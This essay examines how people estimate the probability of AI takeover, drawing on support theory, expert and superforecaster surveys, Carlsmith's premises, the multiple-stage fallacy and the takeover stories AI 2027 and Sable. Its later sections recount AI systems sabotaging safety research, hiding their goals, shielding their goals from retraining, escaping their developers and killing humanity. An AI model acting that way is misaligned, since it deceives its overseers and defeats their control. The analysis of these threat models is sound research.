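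In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true tends to increase their confidence in it. To explain how something could happen, a person has to assume that it does, and the assumption affects which evidence they look for and how they interpret it. Having people explain the opposite outcome can counteract this effect. Readers of a long takeover scenario assume for many pages that the takeover happens, which is another reason to read an equally careful story in which humans keep control.

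Repetition may also make an event seem likelier. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated the frequency of some causes and underestimated that of others, which the researchers attributed partly to how often people had come across each cause and how memorable it was. By analogy, people may overestimate the likelihood of a takeover plot they know from films compared with one that nobody has dramatized.

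### Support theory and unpacking

Tversky and Koehler brought many of these findings together in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them must be:

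P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and for B. The theory also assumes that a general description usually gets no more support than an explicit list of what it covers. "Homicide", for example, usually gets no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". The theory further assumes that the list gets no more support than its items would get in total if people considered them one by one. Unpacking an event into such a list therefore tends to make the event seem more probable, and unpacking the alternative tends to make the event seem less probable.

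Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's support for "AI takeover" is 1 and her support for "no AI takeover" is 9. She judges the probability of takeover to be 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If someone then lists three routes to takeover, and this raises its support to 2, her estimate rises to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%. If they also list ways humans might keep control, and this raises the support for "no AI takeover" to 18, her estimate returns to 10%. Her estimate can change in this way even if she already knew about every item on both lists.

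Doctors are prone to the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. A random half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above". The others gave probabilities for the same list with three more diagnoses added. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as the last four items on the long list, but doctors gave it an average of 50%, compared with a total of 69% for the four. Doctors who saw the short list gave gastroenteritis 31%, and those who saw the long list gave it 16%.

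In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for between one and ten years, or live for more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this experiment, at least, we know that each group overestimated the probability of the outcome it was asked about.

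The doctors might have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was likely. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that they had told these physicians that others were judging different outcomes. They also asked some medical students for the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and others for the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If people overrated whatever they had to judge, this total should also have exceeded 100%. The excess appears when an alternative bundles several possibilities under one vague label.

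Unpacking can influence decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they mentioned only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when they also mentioned four more serious conditions. In a debate about pausing AI, a speaker who lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe may gain support in the same way, even from listeners who could have named all five.

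Evidence that fits every possibility can make all of them seem more likely. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people to judge the chance that a social science student was majoring in each of four subjects, and all but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher when the student had taken a course typical of social science, such as statistics, than when the course was French literature. A statistics course fits all four majors, but it can't make all of them more probable. News of rapid AI progress might similarly raise people's estimates for both takeover and lasting human control if they judged each alone.

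Unpacking also affects lawyers' judgments. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* found that they gave higher probabilities to possible trial results when the description was more detailed. But the effect isn't universal. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities people give to separate possibilities add up to too much in some cases and too little in others. Support theory doesn't allow for this when there are only two possibilities, because it predicts that their probabilities will add up to exactly 100%.

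### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants sell scenarios to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Managers imagine a wide range of futures and work out a full story of how each could happen. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts, who considered how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. *Mind Wide Open*, an article about the book on the economics site Econlib, summarizes the results.

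Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. After they had thought through the scenarios, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average total for Canada was 158%. Noticing an overlooked route to one outcome can justify raising its probability, but not raising the probabilities of all the possible outcomes at once.

The exercise also made the experts less accurate by leading them to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. They could have brought the total back to 100% by dividing each answer by 1.58, which would turn 30% into 19%. That would correct the error only if the stories had inflated every probability in the same proportion, and a good storyteller has no reason to make every outcome equally vivid.

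Tetlock divides experts into open-minded "foxes" and "hedgehogs" who rely on one big theory, and his main finding is that foxes are better forecasters. In this exercise, however, foxes who specialized in the country in question were the worst affected. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange scenarios. Specialists may know enough to fill in each story with convincing details. If so, knowing a lot about AI and being open to unusual ideas would not protect someone from a takeover story, and might make them more susceptible.

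Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the alternatives to a favored diagnosis to reduce overconfidence. Tetlock's experts unpacked the alternatives, but their probabilities added up to more than 100%. The recommendation is compatible with that result if people who unpack several outcomes must also make their probabilities add up to 100%.

### The wording of surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Everybody judged how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, and each person also received one of three differently worded questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey assigned these questions at random, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the wording or from chance.

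| What researchers judged | Number of people | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" effects of human-level AI, as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. People might also use an obedient system to make a weapon, for example. The question that names loss of control should therefore receive a lower probability than the general question, but its median is twice as high. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among their forecasters. By contrast, adding a time limit of 100 years, which narrows the claim without explaining how extinction would happen, lowered the answers, as it should.

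The doubling of the median exaggerates a small difference between the groups. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. That share was 47% in one group and 51% in the other. With groups of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is almost 5 points in either direction, so chance alone could have produced it. The 2022 survey also found medians of 5% and 10% for the two questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only 149 and 162 people answered them.

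Even if the difference is real, researchers may have interpreted the questions differently. Some may have thought the second question asked how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. Others may have thought that "AI advances causing human extinction" excluded cases where people were partly to blame. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three questions as mostly consistent.

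The last row of the table may be better evidence for support theory. The researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. That category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and they also had to assume that human-level AI will exist, which should make disaster more likely. But the mean answer was 9%. For the general extinction question the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with a different audience. Spelling out the alternatives and requiring a total of 100% seems to have lowered the higher estimates, since the medians are the same. The questions differ in other ways, so only an experiment that changed this one feature could show whether it caused the difference.

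Changes in wording have had much larger effects on forecasts of when AI will match humans, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks.

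In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest concern, while 11% named malicious use. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction, because someone can take a 5% risk seriously and still worry more about harms they consider almost certain.

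The wording of a question can greatly change how people without expertise in AI estimate its risks. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw the odds of some other improbable events.

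## Takeover estimates built step by step

Someone who answers a single question about extinction has to weigh everything at once, and their answer can change with the question's wording. The alternative is to divide the path to takeover into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates the probability that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070 and that this is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

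His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their plans realistically account for what gaining power over people would do for them. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

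| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
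| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. The first five premises describe a takeover, and their product is 5.4%. The last is mostly a judgment about how bad a future run by such systems would be.

Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at only 40% because a system with imperfect objectives is good enough if it behaves well in the situations it will meet, and he expected tests to reveal many problems unless systems deceived their testers. He put disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. After such a disaster, governments might also ban the systems responsible.

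In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Modest increases in several steps can double the product. It doubles if timelines and high-impact failures each rise from 65% to 75%, incentives rise from 80% to 92%, and the two 40% figures rise to 46%. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

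Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises, to see whether the number of steps affected the answer. He gave 65% to timelines as before, 35% to alignment difficulty, and 20% to systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. These also multiply to about 5%. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps. The shorter argument should have the higher probability, because it doesn't require strong incentives and so covers every future the longer one does and some others. But before rounding it comes to 4.6%, against 5.1% for the longer one. Carlsmith treats differences of that size as noise.

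### Superforecasters on the same premises

Good Judgment, a company that collects forecasts from people with outstanding records in prediction tournaments (superforecasters), later asked some of them to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results. The participants, some of whom were AI experts, first reviewed Carlsmith's report and made forecasts alone. They then challenged each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

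| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about what people would build and much less worried about what would happen next. They thought it twice as likely as he did that the world would reach the point where dangerous systems are tempting to use. Multiplying the steps up to a trillion-dollar disaster, however, gives similar probabilities for both. If that disaster happened, the superforecasters gave humanity a 95% chance of keeping or regaining control, while Carlsmith gave it 60%. Their overall takeover estimates, 5% for Carlsmith and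 1% for the superforecasters, don't show where they disagreed.

That 1% is the superforecasters' median for all six premises being true, and it is five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. One possible reason is that people give lower answers when they go step by step. But taking medians can also produce such a gap, even when every forecaster is consistent. With three forecasters and two steps, the first might give the steps 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their probabilities for both steps happening are then 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

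The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) arrives by 2070. This is compatible with 1% by 2070, because it covers another 130 years, includes any route to the disaster, and assumes AGI, to which they gave a 40% chance by 2070. They had given APS systems an 80% chance by the same date, and Carlsmith wondered whether the two definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

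He lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much, their accuracy on questions decades away was unproven, and he had already expected thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. But he accepted that lower numbers from them had to reduce his estimate if higher numbers would have raised it.

All these estimates date from 2021 to 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. The estimates are more useful for showing how the method works than for forecasting.

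### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. Yudkowsky discussed this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's reasoning, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

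Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy when someone lists many stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a number that is too small. He describes three ways this happens.

One mistake in these estimates is failing to assume that the earlier stages happened. A forecaster in 2015 who imagined Trump arriving at the convention with the most delegates also had to imagine that the forecaster's own view of Trump had been badly wrong. Even people who know this tend to revise too little, because imagining a surprise changes their views less than witnessing it.

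An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose takeover needs six steps and there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the dangerous kind, AI is hard to control and institutions are weak, so each step has a 90% chance of happening, while in the safe kind each has a 30% chance. At the outset, each step has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. The correct probability of takeover is about 27%, because once the first step has happened, the world is probably the dangerous kind. The second step then has a 75% chance, and the later steps have chances of 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% if all the earlier ones have happened.

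People are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 1. Trump's 74% in the markets would require something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention, and Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without a market behind them. This reluctance makes the final estimate depend on how many steps the story is split into. A forecaster who gives a step 60% should give about 77% to each half if he splits it into two equally likely parts. If 77% feels too high and he writes 70% for each, the step's probability falls to 49% although he has learned nothing new, and a skeptic can lower it further by adding more splits.

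Small changes to the probability of each step compound quickly. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 80% each multiply to about 26%. Few people could justify choosing 60% over 80% for a single step in the middle of an AI scenario, yet making that choice at all six steps changes the result more than fivefold.

The last problem is that a listed stage may be only one way of reaching the next, so the estimate leaves out other routes. Carlsmith accepted this about his own premises and called his 5% a lower bound. A laboratory could build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that nobody found attractive to deploy could escape into use. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

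It is debatable whether this is a fallacy. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader complains that the name conflates breaking an event into stages with making mistakes while doing so. Another sees no evidence that the mistakes are common, and a third reports that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions down like this all the time. Arbital's later *Multiple stage fallacy* is more guarded and calls the fallacy "purported". It grants that Silver may have been right to start with a low probability for Trump, but criticizes what his stages implied about Trump's chances once he had got through the first four. Yudkowsky's essay describes well how a forecast can go wrong, but one surprising election can't show how often that happens.

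Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman had broken the estimate into about thirty steps. In a reply appended to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he said that each probability had always been conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. One commenter thought it was harder than it sounded to estimate conditional probabilities over so many steps. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely reason was that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case somebody would probably develop the technology to revive people too.

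The risk of error in a step-by-step estimate doesn't make a single overall guess better. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to critics that people can miss how many conditions a claim depends on if nobody breaks it down. Someone who estimates a 30% chance of AI takeover may never have considered that somebody would have to deploy the system and everybody else would have to fail to stop it.

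### Conditioning every step: Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Many takeover stories assume AI that can do nearly any human job for $25 an hour or less. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043. They knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and made every estimate conditional on the steps before it. The last row below combines five separate estimates.

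| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Industry produces cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemic and depression do not derail any of this | 38% |

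Critics still accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the fallacy. They were especially suspicious of the 16% for running costs, because that row assumes that the algorithms already exist, and companies would surely use them to design better software and chips. They argued that such a low number looked like an estimate made without the assumption. Others replied that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said their figures were conditional, and that a reader who finds a conditional probability too low disagrees with them about AI but hasn't shown that they committed the fallacy. The defenders are right about this, because nobody can tell from a number alone whether its author really imagined the earlier steps or just expects hardware to improve slowly.

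The disagreement still matters a great deal. Raising only the probability for the running-costs step, from 16% to 50%, brings the total to a little over 1%, which contradicts the paper's title.

Conditioning each step on the earlier ones also doesn't account for routes that the list of steps leaves out. In one critic's example, success depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if the quantities follow a bell curve, the chance that their sum is above average is 50%, because high values can offset low ones. Similarly, AI might reach $25 an hour through efficient software on ordinary chips, or through inefficient software on very cheap chips. The comparison doesn't refute Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimate, since they did consider software much more efficient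 than the brain. But a list of separate requirements still needs an argument that each one is required.

The derailment row caused a different confusion. A critic noted that once the first five steps have happened, little time is left before 2043 for anything to derail them. One of the two authors replied that he meant events that come before AGI and stop it arriving. That makes sense, but then the earlier rows have to assume no derailment, and the 38% belongs at the top of the list. The product is the same as long as everyone estimates the rows that way. If somebody reads the first five rows as already allowing for wars and regulation, the table counts those setbacks twice, and the answer should be about 1.1%.

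Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also wrote that getting above 10% seemed to need unreasonably high probabilities. Ten estimates averaging about 79% are enough to reach 10%. An estimate of 79% may well be too high for some steps, but the feeling that it is too high for all of them is the reluctance Yudkowsky warned about.

Their deadline is still many years away, so developments since 2023 can only show whether some of the steps are becoming more or less likely. Algorithms have advanced quickly. AI companies now use their own models for much of their programming, so AI has begun to speed up the work that the later steps depend on, as the critics said it would. On learning, Sanders and Allyn-Feuer argued that a program can master a board game by playing itself millions of times, whereas an AI that drives must learn on real roads, where practice is slow and expensive. Driverless taxis now carry paying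 passengers in several American cities, but their developers needed years of road testing to get there, so both sides can cite them as evidence. For many office tasks that models can already do, running them costs far less than $25 an hour. This doesn't settle whether the 16% is right, because that estimate is for a system that could do almost everything.

Companies have also spent heavily on chips and power, but robots are still far from doing most manual work. No derailment has stopped AI development so far, though two of the five kinds look more plausible than they did. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a delay caused by an AI system's behavior, and Senator Sanders's bill would be a derailment by regulation if it passed.

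Early progress on one step can make several others more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that if the algorithms arrived only in 2038, very little time would be left to train AI on nearly every human task. If they arrive in 2030, thirteen years remain until 2043, and the chances of learning fast enough, cutting costs and building the robots all improve. Someone who revised the 60% for algorithms but left the rest of the table unchanged would be making the first mistake Yudkowsky describes.

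### Many routes to takeover

The disjunctive reply rejects the list of steps. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) answers critics who say that AI risk requires a long series of events, such as an AI escaping, growing powerful and avoiding detection. He argues that there are several pathways to disaster, each sufficient by itself, and that people must deal with all of them. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) describes some of the ways an AI could gain an advantage over humans. Computing power might already be plentiful when someone finds the right program, so that it could run at great scale immediately. AI might come to think much faster than people, or repeatedly improve its own design, or AI systems might gain power collectively. He adds that an AI could cause a catastrophe with an advantage that falls short of complete dominance.

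How much such a list should raise an estimate of takeover depends on what the routes have in common. Suppose each of four routes has a 10% probability. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI wants power and has escaped its developers' control, that every route requires this, and that each then independently works half the time. Each route still has a 10% probability, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19%, and a fifth route of the same kind would add about half a percentage point. In a 2016 post on how AIs could gain a decisive advantage, Sotala says his four routes are not mutually exclusive. An AI that had gradually acquired power could later find a way to become far more powerful, and adding up the routes' probabilities would count that future twice.

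Most of these routes also belong to a single step in Carlsmith's argument, from serious damage to disempowerment. If there were enough of them to make that step certain, his total would rise from 5% to 13%. The superforecasters' product would rise from 0.2% to about 4%, a much larger proportional increase, but it would still be small because the earlier steps would remain as doubtful as before.

Long lists of routes can lead to an error similar to the multiple-stage fallacy. People who hesitate to write 99% for a necessary step may hesitate just as much to write 1% for a far-fetched route. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance of at least one, but at 1% each the chance is less than 10%. As with unpacking, the list can raise a reader's estimate even if the reader already knew everything on it.

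The routes can also interact. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that a remedy for one way AI could go wrong can aggravate another. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes some dangers less likely, but it also helps concentrate power in a few hands. So Sotala's advice to deal with every route has to mean considering them together, and the probability of each route depends on what people do about the others.

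### Survival as the outcome that needs many steps

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, goes much further than Sotala. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks many things must go right for us to survive.

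By his account, at least one leading organization must have a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out before a rival builds something dangerous. Researchers must notice every lethal technical problem early and solve most of them without an AGI to study. The organization must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure and keep its technology from leaking, and governments must not obstruct the effort. He allows that strength in one area can offset weakness in another, so good enough technical solutions might make up for a badly run team or poor global coordination. He still thinks many separate things have to go right at once.

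The logic is the same as Carlsmith's with the outcomes swapped. People survive if any one of six things needed for takeover doesn't happen, whereas a list of six things needed for survival means that takeover follows if any one fails. Multiplying the probabilities on either list can give a misleading answer, even if the arithmetic is correct, when some of the items aren't necessary. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that both kinds of model are simplifications, and that a disaster might need two conditions together or a third by itself.

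Soares considers the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the requirements are correlated. A civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, and adding requirements can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. With the two kinds of world from the earlier example, if six things must go right and each has a 60% chance, survival has a probability of 27% when they all depend on the same underlying competence, compared with 5% if they were independent. The 27% falls to about 3% if the competent kind of world has a probability of only 5%.

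His case therefore rests mainly on his low opinion of human competence. As evidence, he cites the American government's early response to COVID-19, including its restrictions on private testing. This is relevant but selective. Carlsmith mentions cases that point the other way: fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely refrained from human cloning.

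A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares takes it as nearly certain that an early AGI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Most of the superforecasters' doubt was about almost the same step. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that needed about 72 hours of self-play to surpass what people had learned about the board game Go over 2,500 years. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues similarly that AGI able to do science and engineering could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of several would let it quickly outperform them.

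These are reasons to give disempowerment a probability above the superforecasters' 5%, but they are weaker reasons for near certainty. Bensinger calls the Go result a strong hint, though not a proof, about scientific work that depends on physical data. Even an AI that outperformed people at research would not necessarily be able to overpower them while they resisted. Soares's conclusion also depends on other steps. To get above 90% from Carlsmith's six premises, the premises would have to average more than 98% each. Soares would reply that these are the wrong premises, and that most futures in which one of them fails end in ruin by another route. But Carlsmith said that if he learned that any of his premises were false, he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century.

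## Published takeover stories and how they have fared

Carlsmith gives probabilities for his premises, but they run to 2070, so it will be a long time before anyone can check them. Published takeover stories contain many dated events but few probabilities. The two most discussed are *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, and the story of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September.

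### The plot and endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain uses each AI model to speed up work on the next. *AI 2027* measures the speedup as the number of weeks of ordinary progress on algorithms that OpenBrain makes in one week. The speedup is 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027, when AI takes over all the coding. By September it is about 50, and OpenBrain's model Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher, with superintelligence following in December.

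Before that, Agent-4 gets caught when an older model that monitors it finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research, as if they had been trying to sabotage it. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model, with a Chinese project two months behind.

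In the race ending, they keep using the AI. It cites the race with China to get itself deployed throughout the government and the military, and oversees a rapid build-up of robots. Once it has enough of them, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to models whose reasoning people can read and brings in outside researchers. It builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which happens to use this power mostly for good.

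Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first because it seemed most plausible to them. They say in a footnote that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they were steering toward a good outcome from a difficult starting point. That difficulty is only weak evidence that takeover is likely, because a scheming AI already runs much of the company, including its cybersecurity, when the two endings diverge. A hopeful ending that branched off in 2025 would be a fairer test.

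### Which details the takeover depends on

The race ending would survive the loss of most of its details.

| What the takeover needs | Details that could change |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research until systems far surpass people | The months, the numbered models, a single company in front |
| The systems acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and hide them | The particular goals, the sabotaged safety research |
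| People see warning signs and carry on | The Chinese theft, the leaked memo, the committee |
| The systems gain enough control of machines, weapons or institutions to overpower people | The robot factories |
| They use it | The bioweapon |

Some details are harder to classify. The theft of Agent-2 isn't necessary, but it shortens the American lead, which is one of the committee's reasons for carrying on. Without the theft, the pressure in the third row would have to come from somewhere else, such as a rival American company. The dates can change, but the speed matters more, because people would have many more chances to respond if superintelligence came ten years after the first warning signs. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

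### What the authors say about its probability

*AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy, and it recommends neither of its endings. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he called the probability of "literally this scenario" extremely small and said that every added claim lowers it, but he expects broad similarities between the story and what happens. The scenario gives no probability for either ending. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, which covers every way that could happen.

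The date is also easy to misread. The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. The most likely year can still have a low probability, such as one in eight.

They also lose confidence in their forecast before the takeover begins. They have run more than 30 rounds of a game in which players act out the development of AGI, starting from the scenario's April 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they start there because it is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In some games the AI follows human intentions, in others it doesn't, and a few end in a third world war. In the scenario, Agent-4 and its scheming come five months after April 2027, so every step that makes *AI 2027* a takeover story is in the part its authors trust least.

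### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares's story begins when a fictional company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, using an enormous number of chips at once. Sable reasons in a form that nobody at Galvanic can read. It works out that further training might change its goals, and arranges its thoughts to prevent this. Later it copies itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and holds back rival AI projects. It engineers a virus that leaves survivors with cancer, and governments turn over more and more computing power to AI in search of treatments. In the end Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent and humanity dies out.

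The conclusion requires Sable to have aims that nobody chose, conceal them, escape control and become strong enough to win. The mathematics and the cancers are illustrations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the story no date and don't expect events to follow it, but they assert with great confidence that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They compare the situation to chess, where a beginner can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. Kokotajlo and his co-authors make the same comparison when their story reaches AI systems that outthink people.

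If this is right, the argument doesn't depend on whether the virus plot is convincing. But a chess game starts with equal pieces, and Sable starts on its owner's computers with no money and no body. Whether it could get from there to a winning position is close to the question on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most. The plot is some help with that question, because it gives doubters a specific sequence of moves to examine.

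The two stories reach the same ending by different routes. Agent-4 never needs to escape, because people give it power. Takeover could therefore happen in more ways than either story suggests on its own, although both routes require an AI that conceals its aims from its developers. The stories are also not independent, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to do safety research at MIRI, where Soares and Yudkowsky work.

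### Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls AI 2027 a work of fiction made to look like science. He compares it to the Linda problem, because people love vivid scenarios and are bad at judging their probability. He also complains that it describes no alternatives and doesn't estimate how likely any would be. That complaint is only partly fair, since the story has two endings, as he concedes in a footnote, and the supporting forecasts give probability distributions for when AI will surpass human programmers and how fast it will improve afterwards. But he is right that the story doesn't give the probability that an AI will scheme, or that it will win if it does.

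Marcus supposes that the story needs eight independent developments, gives each a 5% chance, which he calls generous, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. He gives no argument for 5%, and the developments are not independent, because AI that could do all of a company's coding would make the later advances more likely. If each had a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the product would be 1.7%. Marcus's figure also applies to only one ending, in which bioengineered humanlike creatures have replaced us within a decade. Kokotajlo already agrees that the exact story is extremely improbable, so the calculation doesn't address the claim he defends.

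Marcus's complaint that the story offers narrative in place of evidence is stronger. Each model is more impressive than the last, but he finds no real account of how OpenBrain gets from one to the next. When a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the scene moves to the White House, where the President's advisers agree that AGI is near. He dismisses "neuralese", the reasoning in long strings of numbers, as science-fiction jargon.

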